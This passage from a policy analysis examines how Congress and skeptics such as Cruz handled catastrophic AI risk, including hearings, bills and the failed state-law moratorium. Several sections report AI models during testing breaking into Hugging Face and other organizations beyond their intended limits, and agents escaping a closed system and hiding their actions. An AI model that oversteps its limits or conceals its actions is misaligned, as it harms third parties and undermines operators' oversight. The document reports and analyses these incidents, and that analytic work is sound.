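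Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and 18 other Democrats also asked Speaker Mike Johnson to hold open hearings with the companies' chief executives. They called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine", Common Dreams reported. Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta the same day and told them to pause development.

Senators from both parties questioned OpenAI in September about the Hugging Face breach. On September 9, Richard Blumenthal asked Sam Altman for records and argued that the breach shows the need for mandatory independent audits, which his bill with Josh Hawley would require (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). Hawley announced an investigation the next day and gave OpenAI until October 1 to provide internal messages and technical details. The central question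 in his letter was "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (WGAU, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

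Hawley chairs a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, so he could call a hearing without help from Cruz. He held one, titled "Rogue AI", on September 30, and said Altman had declined his invitation. Hawley proposed making developers pay for damage their agents cause. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

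Current law leaves a gap in liability. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended its models to enter Hugging Face's computers. On September 29, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking for a court order rather than money. OpenAI called the suit meritless. A win for the group would give Cruz an example of existing law being adequate, while a loss would strengthen Hawley's case for a new statute.

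### The call to slow down

The alarm in September came from statements by people at AI companies as well as from the incidents. On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, then put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Within days, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and Altman also warned of the dangers. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency".

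President Trump rejected the warnings in increasingly strong terms. On September 13 he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). By the next day he was saying that AI would bring "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, 2026, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*). He then wrote on his social network that the idea that AI threatens humanity was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also compared the idea to past climate scams (Mack and Compton, 2026, *Bipartisan, big tech push for AI regulation comes as Trump claims 'hoax'*).

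Trump gave no evidence about AI systems, and his post is slightly inconsistent, since a hoax would not require a guardrail. The post still mattered to Congress because few Republicans want to vote for a bill their own president might veto. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) links the lack of consensus to his opposition.

Speaker Johnson took a milder line, calling AI "serious" and saying it should be developed safely, but he told the companies they could slow down voluntarily. He ruled out a moratorium because the country would "lose our edge to China", according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). These two positions are hard to reconcile, because if all the leading American companies slowed down, China would gain as much as from a moratorium of the same length. Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the House Democratic leader,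 wanted Congress to act immediately.

### Downing, Norman and Patronis

While Cruz, Rick Scott and Ted Budd were questioning the companies' motives in the Senate, three House Republicans gave Fox News their own reasons for holding back, which Prior also reports. Troy Downing of Montana saw "a false sense of urgency" and said "the hyperbole is misplaced right now". The words "right now" make this a claim about timing. It is at least arguable for human extinction, but much harder to defend for the problem of keeping AI agents inside their tests, because two leading companies had already failed to do that.

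Ralph Norman of South Carolina was asked whether Congress should act before the end of the year. "It's too complex a subject," he said. "You've got to understand it." This is a fair objection to writing a large statute in a few weeks. But Congress had been holding hearings on the subject for more than three years by then, and the models had not become simpler. The objection also applies less to some laws than to others. Legislators would need little expertise to require incident reports, for example, and the reports would help them understand the subject.

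Jimmy Patronis of Florida expected AI to cure cancer and said it needed oversight and "a kill switch". Yet he doubted that Congress had the expertise to direct a new technology. He preferred to repeal Section 230, the 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Repeal would do little about the incidents of 2026, because an AI agent that breaks into a company isn't publishing a user's post. His kill switch would also need rules on which systems must have one, who may use it and when. If Congress lacks the expertise to make those decisions, it would have to give them to an agency.

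Other Republicans wanted a law. Mike Lawler of New York joined Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, to promote a bill on "rogue" agents. The bill would have NIST write standards so that organizations could identify every AI agent on their networks, monitor it and cut off its access. Lawler said the bill was not about stopping AI. The bill is the kind of narrow measure Cruz says he favors, and it would apply before an agent did any harm.

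### Obernolte's change of emphasis

Jay Obernolte, a House Republican who knows the technology, told colleagues in 2023 that evil robots were not the main threat. In September 2026 he told reporters, "The sooner we can act, the better." He mentioned recent "warning shots" and hoped the country would not have "a Chernobyl moment" that really hurt people. By then he had introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan.

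Obernolte's two statements are compatible. The evil robot of science fiction wants to harm people, but a disaster like Chernobyl can happen without any such intent. The reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test, after its operators had disabled some of its protections, which makes it a closer parallel to the incidents of 2026 than Obernolte may have intended. He did change his mind about how soon a serious accident might come and how much he wanted Congress to do about it.

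Obernolte said he believed Trump's comments were about the dangers of excessive regulation, a concern he shares. That is a generous reading of a post that called the threat itself a hoax, but it let Obernolte keep arguing for a bill without contradicting the president.

### What the incidents prove

The incidents refute the claim that such behavior is imaginary. AI systems went beyond the limits their developers had set, or thought they had set, and damaged organizations that had no part in the tests. A member of Congress could have called this science fiction in 2024, but after July 2026 the companies themselves were describing it in public.

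Observers told Time magazine that the OpenAI case was the first real example of loss of control. The term only partly fits, because Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI's staff could have ended the test in June but chose not to because they didn't understand what they were seeing. The case is much more reassuring about the limits of the models' power than about the people monitoring them.

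The incidents don't show that extinction is likely. To cause extinction, an AI system would have to keep working against people for a long time, survive their attempts to shut it down, and gain the means to kill nearly everyone. No model did anything of the kind, and hacking a company is little evidence of whether one could. The incidents also provide little evidence about biological weapons. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is his own estimate and depends on a much longer chain of reasoning than these events can support.

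All of these break-ins happened during tests, before or apart from any public release, and the companies had turned safeguards off to see what the models could do. This is awkward for some safety bills, because a law that only required more testing before release could lead to more accidents like these. That is a reason to set standards for the tests themselves, as Cantwell's framework would.

### The skeptics' best reply

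Skeptics can answer that the models did roughly what their developers asked. The companies told them to hack, removed safeguards and left gaps in the containment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that in both companies' incidents the models seemed to be finishing their assigned tests and not pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model with its own goal, and it considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training. Skeptics can therefore argue that the remedy is better security at a few laboratories, which the companies have strong reasons to provide. They can add that human criminals do far more damage with computers every year.

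This reply is good, but it fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. A model that attacks a real company because its instructions describe a simulation has made an understandable mistake. It's harder to call it a mistake when agents escape from a closed system and try to hide what they are doing. The explanation also comes from the companies, which would rather admit to a badly configured test than to a product they can't control.

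The larger difficulty is that the worry about loss of control has never depended on the system having a will of its own. People who hold it fear that the system will pursue an assigned goal by means nobody wanted, and the distinction matters little to a company that has been hacked. Kok Tin Gan, who runs a cybersecurity firm, told the Associated Press that people should not be surprised if an AI system that chooses its own methods "technically" meets its objective outside the limits they intended (Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

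Some opponents of regulation compare the fear of AI to the panic over Y2K, the fault expected to crash computers on January 1, 2000. DiMella (2026), in *AI hysteria has a Y2K problem*, reports their view that the industry can correct itself without sweeping government action. But Y2K is a poor example of an industry left to itself. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs before the date, bank regulators checked the banks' work, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to help companies share information about the problem. Skeptics can fairly point out that countries that spent much less also had few failures, so some of the money was probably wasted.

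### What would change their minds

Members on both sides have been vague about what evidence would change their minds. Cruz told Politico that there should be rules if there were real risks of catastrophic harm, but did not say how he would recognize one. Lofgren asked in 2024 for empirical data and reliable tests. Norman wants to understand the subject first. On the other side, Sanders would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and Blumenthal wants independent audits, but neither senator has said what result from these procedures would ease his concern.

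A skeptic who thinks the incidents were only badly run exercises should reconsider if a model breaks out while doing ordinary work with its safeguards on, or keeps going after its operators try to shut it down. Someone who fears catastrophe should become less worried if several generations of more capable models stay within their limits under realistic conditions. Anthropic has reported one hopeful sign, the newest model's decision to stop, but says it would need more testing to be confident.

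Either result would be convincing only if outsiders could check it. Anthropic has said it is discussing a review that would give METR, an independent evaluator, access to all the company's transcripts. OpenAI also brought in METR, but Hawley complained that OpenAI's outside auditors "had limited visibility" into the attack and its aftermath, and Blumenthal raised a similar concern. As long as audits are voluntary, the companies decide how much of this evidence Congress sees.

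## The skeptics' influence in the Senate Commerce Committee

A law requiring outside audits would probably have to go through the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST and the rest of the Commerce Department. Cruz fought a much milder bill there in 2024, when he led the minority, and he has set the committee's agenda since January 2025. If skeptics have shaped the Senate's response to catastrophic risk, the committee's record should show some sign of it.

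### How influence on an agenda can be seen

The committee's hearing titles, witness lists, decisions about which bills to mark up, and adopted amendments can help show the skeptics' influence. Amendments are the best evidence, because the bill would read differently without the member who wrote them. Hearing titles and witness lists show what a chair wanted to discuss. A bill's failure to get a markup is the weakest evidence, because most bills never get one under any chair.

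None of this shows a chair's reasons. Since 2025 Cruz, President Trump, most Republican senators and much of the industry have wanted few binding rules on AI, so another Republican chair might have planned the same hearings. Cases in which these pressures conflicted are more informative. In 2024 Cruz faced a Democratic majority and a Democratic White House, and large AI companies supported the bill he was attacking. In 2025 and 2026 another Republican, Josh Hawley, ran his own hearings on AI under the same president.

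### The markup of July 31, 2024

The most important AI safety bill before the committee in 2024 was the Future of AI Innovation Act, by Maria Cantwell, then the chair, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. It would have written the AI Safety Institute into law, so that a new president could not end it by revoking Biden's executive order. The institute would have written voluntary standards and run a program in which companies could have their models tested. Two more Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, were among the sponsors. The AI policy newsletter Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill.

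Cruz prepared dozens of amendments. The day before the markup, an industry source told Axios that these could take hours that other senators did not want to spend. The source also said that Cruz and Cantwell were still negotiating which bills to take up and how to change them.

One of the amendments, which had no co-sponsors, would have replaced the whole bill. It proposed a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's order and in the "AI Bill of Rights", a set of nonbinding principles that the White House published in 2022. It would also have required congressional approval for every major AI rule from the Commerce Department. The moratorium covered federal rules, unlike the later and better-known proposal to suspend state laws.

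At the markup, Cruz accused AI companies of exaggerating the dangers for profit and said the existential ones were "all theoretical". MeriTalk reports that he also described the bill as codifying "a radical AI Safety Institute" run by White House officials and people from big tech. He offered several amendments to cut back Biden's order, but they failed. The committee then approved the bill by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted.

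Cruz did win a change to the text. According to Transformer, his amendment directed the president to prohibit federal rules or guidance saying that AI should be "designed in an equitable way". It also covered guidance that developers should "conduct disparate impact or equity assessments", which check whether a system treats racial or other groups differently. MeriTalk reports that the amendment would also have the White House tell agencies that their AI policies must not teach that one race or sex is superior, or that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. Transformer reports that several of Cruz's amendments passed, while MeriTalk confirms only this one.

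Democrats held 14 of the committee's 27 seats, so the amendment could not have passed if every Democrat had voted against it. Democrats may have accepted it to get the bill out of committee, though neither account includes this explanation. Cruz gained a limit on federal policy about bias, but the committee rejected his position on testing for catastrophic risk.

The official results, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), include several other AI bills:

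| Bill | What it would have done | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Write the AI Safety Institute into law | Voice vote |
| VET AI Act | Have NIST write voluntary guidelines for checking AI systems, including checks by outsiders | Voice vote |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Require disclosures and risk assessments for some high-impact systems | Voice vote |
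| CREATE AI Act | Give researchers access to computing power through a national program | 19–7 |
| Take It Down Act | Ban the publication of sexual deepfakes | Voice vote, in a block with other bills |

The CREATE AI Act was the only AI bill that passed on a roll call. It received 19 votes in favor, so at least five Republicans must have supported it, even though it would have set up the program that Cruz's staff later said could fund censorship tools. Some Republicans on the committee therefore did not follow Cruz in opposing federal AI programs.

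Even under a Democratic chair, the committee was not close to imposing mandatory safety tests on AI developers. Most of the ten AI bills it advanced in a single day ordered studies, training materials or voluntary guidelines. The law firm Mintz, in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), judges that only the Take It Down Act would have changed substantive law. That is too strong, because the firm's own summary of the accountability bill lists disclosure and reporting duties for companies.

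### What became of the bill

The committee approved the institute bill just before the Senate's August recess in an election year, and Mintz thought the timing made passage unlikely. Schumer, the majority leader, still hoped to add AI measures to a funding bill in September or the defense bill in December. Neither ended up including Cantwell and Young's institute bill, which died when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025. Less than three weeks later, Trump revoked the order that had led to the institute's creation. Cruz's amendment on equity died with the bill, but Trump's later order on "woke AI" had a similar aim.

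Cruz may have hurt the bill more by delaying it than by changing its text. Axios reported that the committee had postponed the markup several times because of policy disagreements and scheduling conflicts. An earlier vote would have left the Senate more time to act. But Axios does not say how many of these delays Cruz caused, and after July 31 the next decision was up to Schumer, a Democrat who wanted AI legislation. It would be wrong to blame the bill's failure mainly on Cruz, since the committee on which he was ranking member had approved it.

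Cantwell, Young, Blackburn and John Hickenlooper reintroduced the bill as S. 3952 in early 2026. According to the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), the new version would authorize the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Trump's name for the institute, and would still rely on voluntary standards. Roll Call described the bill in October without mentioning a committee vote.

If Cruz did keep the bill off the agenda, his own objections are a more plausible reason than party loyalty alone, and so is his wish to include any testing body in a larger deal that also overrides state laws. Republicans also control the House Science Committee, which in June 2026 approved a bill to write the same center into law with no votes against. Trump's administration had chosen to keep the center, so a vote to authorize it would not have defied the administration.

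### What the 37 percent estimate measures

In January 2026 Kraus estimated that about 37 percent of the AI bills introduced in the Senate since January 2025 had fallen under the Commerce Committee's jurisdiction. The next two committees, which he does not name, had 16 and 9 percent. Kraus does not explain how he decided what counts as an AI bill, so the figures are best treated as rough.

The estimate measures how many opportunities Cruz had to advance or block a bill, not how he used them. Those opportunities came with the chairmanship, because the Senate's rules set a committee's jurisdiction, which passes from one chair to the next. Cantwell would have had roughly the same share if Democrats had kept the Senate.

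A share of all AI bills is also a poor guide to bills on catastrophic risk, because a plan to train small businesses in AI counts as much as a plan to test the most powerful models. Some important AI bills went to other committees, including Hawley's GUARD Act, which went through Judiciary. Still, anyone who wants NIST to set binding standards needs the Commerce Committee's support or a way around it. Kraus identifies Cruz, the committee's chair, as one of only six Republican senators with their own AI policy framework. Having a written plan and so few competitors in his party gives Cruz unusual freedom to decide what the committee does about AI.

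### The hearings under Cruz

The committee and its subcommittees held at least five hearings mainly about AI between January 2025 and the end of July 2026. These are four of them:

| Date | Title or subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| May 8, 2025 | "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation" | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Lisa Su (chipmaker AMD), Michael Intrator (cloud company CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) |
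| September 10, 2025 | "AI've Got a Plan: America's AI Action Plan" | Michael Kratsios (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy) |
| February 4, 2026 | The future of self-driving cars | A vehicle engineering executive, a chief safety officer, a chief executive and a law professor |
| March 3, 2026 | "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care" | Demetri Giannikopoulos (Rad AI), Brittany Ng (Siemens), Damion Shelton (Agility Robotics), Mark Muro (Brookings Institution) |

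The fifth, on July 30, 2026, was about AI in communications networks. None of the five had catastrophic risk as its announced subject.

The committee also held several hearings on related subjects. Two in October 2025 were about jawboning (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), and one in January 2026 was about technology's effect on young people (Congress.wiki, *Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Measuring What Matters* (2026) announces a hearing on scientific competition with China and another on new transportation technology. Including these would not change the number of hearings on catastrophic risk, though senators and witnesses were free to raise it at any of them.

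Cruz's influence is easiest to see in the May 2025 hearing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) states that the hearing would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation and secure American dominance. Cruz rejected "European-style regulations" in the same announcement. All four witnesses ran or helped run companies that sell AI or the equipment for it. *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that they urged senators to take a hands-off approach.

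In the exchange published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Cantwell asked each witness whether the country needed NIST to support developing standards. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman thought it unnecessary but potentially helpful. She was asking about competitiveness, so their answers are not endorsements of safety tests. But they show that a chair who picks the subject and most of the witnesses does not fully control the testimony, and that the industry disagreed with Cruz about some of NIST's work.

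Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) shows only one witness at the September hearing, Kratsios, whose office would handle waivers under Cruz's SANDBOX Act. A subcommittee led by Ted Budd held the hearing, and the hearing's official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026), takes its title from Trump's policy. The chair, the subcommittee and the White House were all promoting the same program, so we cannot tell from this hearing whose preferences mattered most.

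Budd also led the March 2026 hearing, "Less Hype, More Help". Legis1, a news service, interprets the hearing in *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) as a deliberate turn away from doomsday scenarios. The hearing's title suggests that reading, but "hype" can equally mean exaggerated promises. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd* (2026), doesn't mention doomsday. In it Cruz acknowledges that AI is "not entirely without risks" and gives two present harms as examples, workers facing changes in the job market and children using AI online. Three of the four witnesses came from companies, and the fourth, Muro, studies regional economies.

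The February hearing addressed safety but not AI catastrophe. In his opening statement, transcribed in Hearing Database's *Hearings to examine the future of self-driving cars* (2026), Cruz argued that autonomous vehicles could save lives. Whether they do is a proper question for a committee that oversees transportation, but it has little to do with whether a more general system could escape its operators' control.

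The July hearing took place on the same day that Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins and nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. The hearing notice, included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces November 18 Markup* (2026), lists stronger cybersecurity among the benefits AI might bring to communications networks. Committees plan hearings well ahead, so the timing was probably a coincidence. Hawley held a hearing devoted to the incidents two months later.

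The absence of catastrophe from these titles may not be a result of Cruz's skepticism. Cantwell has no record of dismissing the danger, yet while she was chair, a September 2023 hearing was about transparency in AI, and the July 2024 hearing at which Vance spoke was about privacy. When Cruz took over, the subjects changed from protecting consumers to removing barriers for companies, but catastrophic risk had not been the main subject of those earlier hearings either.

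### Which bills Cruz brought up

Cruz did schedule votes on AI harms, mainly those affecting children. The agenda for August 5, 2026, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Kids Safety Markup* (2026), includes three AI bills:

- the CHATBOT Act, by Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat;
- the Youth AI Privacy Act, by Ed Markey;
- a bill on the safety of AI toys, by Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican.

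Two of the three bills either had no Republican sponsor or were led by a Democrat with a Republican co-sponsor, so Cruz was not simply favoring his own party. According to Legis1, the committee had also approved a bill in February by Budd and John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, to create a network of automated laboratories that use AI. These choices fit Cruz's light-touch policy.

He can also move quickly when he wants a bill. In June 2026 he introduced a bill on college sports with Cantwell and others. The committee held a hearing on it on June 3 and scheduled a markup for June 18, and he and Cantwell hosted a roundtable between those dates. John Thune, the majority leader, then promised a floor vote. College sports is an easier subject than AI, and Cantwell was a partner from the start. But the speed makes it harder to blame the slow progress of AI bills on a crowded calendar alone.

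The bill by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is the best-known Senate proposal for testing advanced models. According to Roll Call, it would have the Department of Energy run the testing program and evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, foreign adversaries using a system as a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties or labor markets. The Senate has a separate committee for energy, so Cruz may not have been the chair who could schedule the bill. Its lack of a vote counts against him only if the Senate referred it to Commerce.

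Cruz's talks with Thune and Amy Klobuchar are better evidence, because his central role in them is undisputed. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that, besides the duty of care, the negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products. They also discussed a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block the release of a model it considered unsafe. In return, the bill would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. A power to block releases would have gone far beyond the voluntary institute that Cruz called radical in 2024.

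Trump suggested on September 14 that he would not sign new rules, while Cruz was negotiating over a stricter policy. That Cruz and the White House unusually disagreed counts against the idea that Cruz used his chairmanship only to prevent a law on catastrophic risk. He still may not have wanted such a law enough to make concessions, since senators also negotiate to weaken a bill or to win preemption of state laws.

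Several people contributed to the stalemate. Cantwell had publicly raised concerns by September 9, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) attributes the trouble to disagreement over how far the bill should go. In October, Roll Call reported that Cantwell was not involved in negotiating Thune's bill, although Rozen's sources said she had weighed in. Leaving out the committee's senior Democrat made agreement harder and suggests that Cruz and Thune preferred to negotiate with someone whose demands were closer to theirs. Roll Call also reported that Cruz wanted "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety, but did not specify what they would do.

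Time was also short. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican promoting a narrower bill, told Everett and Gold (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that a broad AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably after it. When the talks stopped later that month, Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement, according to Everett and Gold. A chair can schedule a vote without it, but the bill would still have needed Democratic votes on the floor.

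### What Hawley did with his subcommittees

Hawley's "Rogue AI" hearing on September 30, 2026, is a useful comparison because he shares a party and a president with Cruz but has said for years that he believes AI companies are dangerous. The hearing took place in a Homeland Security subcommittee whose formal responsibilities are disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census.

The five witnesses were Chris Painter of the evaluator METR; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception; former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo; law professor Paul Ohm; and Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity company Dragos. None worked for a leading AI developer, whereas every witness at Cruz's May 2025 hearing was a senior executive of an AI or computing company. But Hawley had invited Altman, so the absence of developers was not entirely his choice.

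In his testimony, Hobbhahn recommended that Congress require evaluations during a model's development and internal use, and that developers preserve the written reasoning of AI agents so that people can trace what the agents did. Ohm wanted strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm even if nobody could prove carelessness. He also thought that existing consumer protection and injury law could address part of the problem, which is closer to Cruz's view.

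Hawley's choice of subject and witnesses did not win over his Republican colleagues, and senators from both parties mostly kept the positions they already held. Rick Scott repeatedly raised the threat from the Chinese Communist Party, and Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind China. Ashley Moody of Florida asked about incident reporting and transparency, but she was mainly concerned with fraud and harm to children. The Democrats focused on mandatory standards.

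Hawley also leads a Judiciary subcommittee, whose record contrasts less with Cruz's. In July 2025 it held a hearing on AI companies' use of copyrighted books, and that September it heard from parents whose children had died or been harmed after using chatbots. Both hearings dealt with present harms, and the GUARD Act came out of this work. The Judiciary hearing that dealt most directly with catastrophe, with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, took place in 2023, when Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee and Hawley was the ranking member.

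The two senators' hearings show that a Republican chair in 2025–26 had real freedom to choose subjects and witnesses. Neither the party nor the White House stopped Hawley from holding a hearing about rogue agents, so Cruz did not have to plan his about removing barriers. But the timing also differed. Hawley held his hearing after the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, while four of the five Commerce hearings took place before anyone had disclosed them. Cruz might have planned a different series if he had started in August 2026.

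It is also unclear whether a less skeptical chair of Commerce would have produced a law. As a subcommittee chair, Hawley could call hearings but did not control the full committee's markups, and he had not obtained a vote on his testing bill by the end of September. Commerce has a broader jurisdiction, more bills and closer ties to the industries it oversees than Hawley's subcommittee on disaster management. Under Cantwell, with a sympathetic president and majority leader, Commerce's most ambitious institutional bill on AI safety called only for voluntary measures and still failed to become law.

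The chair's effect on the committee will be easier to isolate in January 2027 than it was in January 2025. In 2025 the committee and the presidency changed parties in the same month, so their effects could not be separated. In 2027 Cantwell is in line to take the chair back while Trump remains president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming chairs have already promised oversight of AI companies. The comparison between the two years will still be imperfect, because the alarm over the incidents of 2026 will be recent and Senate Democrats are considering other ways to act quickly on AI (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). If they create the select committee that Hickenlooper wants, some of the hearings that Cruz could have held will move out of the Commerce Committee.

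## The skeptics' influence in the House and on the floor

Outside the Senate Commerce Committee, the skeptics' record is mixed. The House paid little attention to catastrophic risk before 2026, but skeptics twice failed to achieve their most ambitious goal, getting Congress to block state AI laws. Several of the Republicans who stopped them had no particular interest in AI catastrophe.

### The House task force report

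In February 2024, House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to recommend AI policy. The task force, led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, published its report on December 17. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) describes the report as having 253 pages, 15 chapters and 89 recommendations. The chapters cover subjects such as privacy, health care, agriculture and energy, and none is about catastrophic risk.

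The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules on advanced AI, found the word "catastrophic" only once in the task force's report, in a footnote, and complained that the report does not discuss AI agents escaping human control. The word count is a crude test, because the report does deal with weapons. Its chapter on open-source models recommends that Congress evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, keep monitoring the risks of open models, and focus on demonstrable harms and physical threats. The task force found little evidence so far for restricting open models, which was also Lofgren's view that year.

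The Center for AI Policy thought the report implicitly assumes that AI will never be able to coach terrorists in making such weapons. That goes too far, since the report recommends evaluating the threat. But the task force did not propose required tests for dangerous abilities or discuss loss of control.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favors light regulation, praised the report for "rejecting alarmist 'AI doom' scenarios". However, the report left the subject out rather than rejecting it, and Lieu had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Because the report needed the agreement of 24 members from both parties, it was likely to avoid the subjects that divided them most. The result still suited the skeptics, because it gave the House a bipartisan AI policy without binding rules on catastrophic risk.

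Groups concerned with present harms were unhappy with the report too. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute thought it was "heavily tipped in favor of AI adoption". From the other side, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute complained that it "completely punts" on the growing number of state AI laws, a subject House Republicans took up five months later.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on House Energy and Commerce added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to President Trump's main tax and spending bill. They chose that bill because the Senate can pass budget legislation of this kind with a simple majority, without Democratic votes. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the AI provision and would have voted no if she had.

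Senate rules restrict such bills to taxes and spending, so Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal money. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new funds for broadband and AI infrastructure would have to suspend their AI laws. Neither version replaced the state rules with federal ones, and both could have stopped states from regulating not only the most powerful models but also deepfakes, hiring software and chatbots for children.

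The moratorium drew a wide range of opponents because it was so broad. On June 27, 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove it. Lieu later said that 20 Republican attorneys general and 130 Republican state lawmakers also opposed it.

Cruz tried to save the provision by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. On June 29 they agreed to shorten the ban to five years and to exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and joined Maria Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 in the early hours of July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

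Opponents of preemption have cited that vote ever since, but it exaggerates how unpopular the idea was. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and once he had lost, senators who had supported it gained nothing by defending it on the record. His failure to find 50 votes is better evidence of opposition, because Republicans held 53 seats and could have lost three of their own votes and still passed the moratorium with the vice president's help.

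### Why Blackburn broke with Cruz

Blackburn said the provision could let big technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass a children's online safety law and a privacy law before it stopped states from protecting their citizens. She did not cite human extinction or engineered viruses among her concerns.

Blackburn's concern for each of the three groups had a political background. She had spent years on the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms take reasonable steps to protect minors and which died in the House in 2024. Her state, Tennessee, has a large music industry, and in 2024 it passed the ELVIS Act to stop people from using AI to copy singers' voices without permission. Her concern for conservatives came from the same distrust of technology companies as Jordan's and Cruz's complaints about censorship. She and Cruz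 agreed that these companies had treated conservatives unfairly, but she concluded that states should keep their power to regulate them.

The compromise did not satisfy her because the phrase "undue or disproportionate burden" would have given companies an argument against almost any law that cost them money. Companies could have challenged the ELVIS Act in court even though the deal was supposed to protect it.

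The governors objected more generally that the ban took power from the states without a thoughtful public debate, and called it "the antithesis of what our founders envisioned". Josh Hawley, who does worry about loss of control, also opposed it. The coalition included people who feared AI catastrophe, people who feared for children or musicians, and people who just didn't want the federal government to overrule their state. Cruz's defeat shows that a broad moratorium was unpopular, but it is poor evidence that senators had come to accept the warnings of catastrophe.

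### A hearing about California

Supporters of preemption soon tried again. On September 18, 2025, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, chaired a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing called "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" The House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) contains the full transcript.

The hearing's title was a question about who should regulate AI, worded so that one of the two answers sounded ridiculous. In his opening statement, Issa said that Americans innovate, the Chinese duplicate and Europeans regulate, and he grouped his own state's government with the Europeans. He warned that about a thousand state proposals could create a "patchwork". Three of the four witnesses favored light federal regulation. Only Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, spoke mainly against preemption of state laws.

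Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas used catastrophic risk as an argument against state laws in his testimony. He said that AI had made it easier for bad actors to create biological weapons, while defenses had not kept pace. He concluded that only the federal government should regulate how companies train the most advanced models, and that state laws must not hold those models back because the country would need them for its defense. His argument for leaving this regulation to the federal government is strong, since a pathogen would not stop at a state border. But that is a reason to pass a federal safety law, and in September 2025 Congress was nowhere near passing one.

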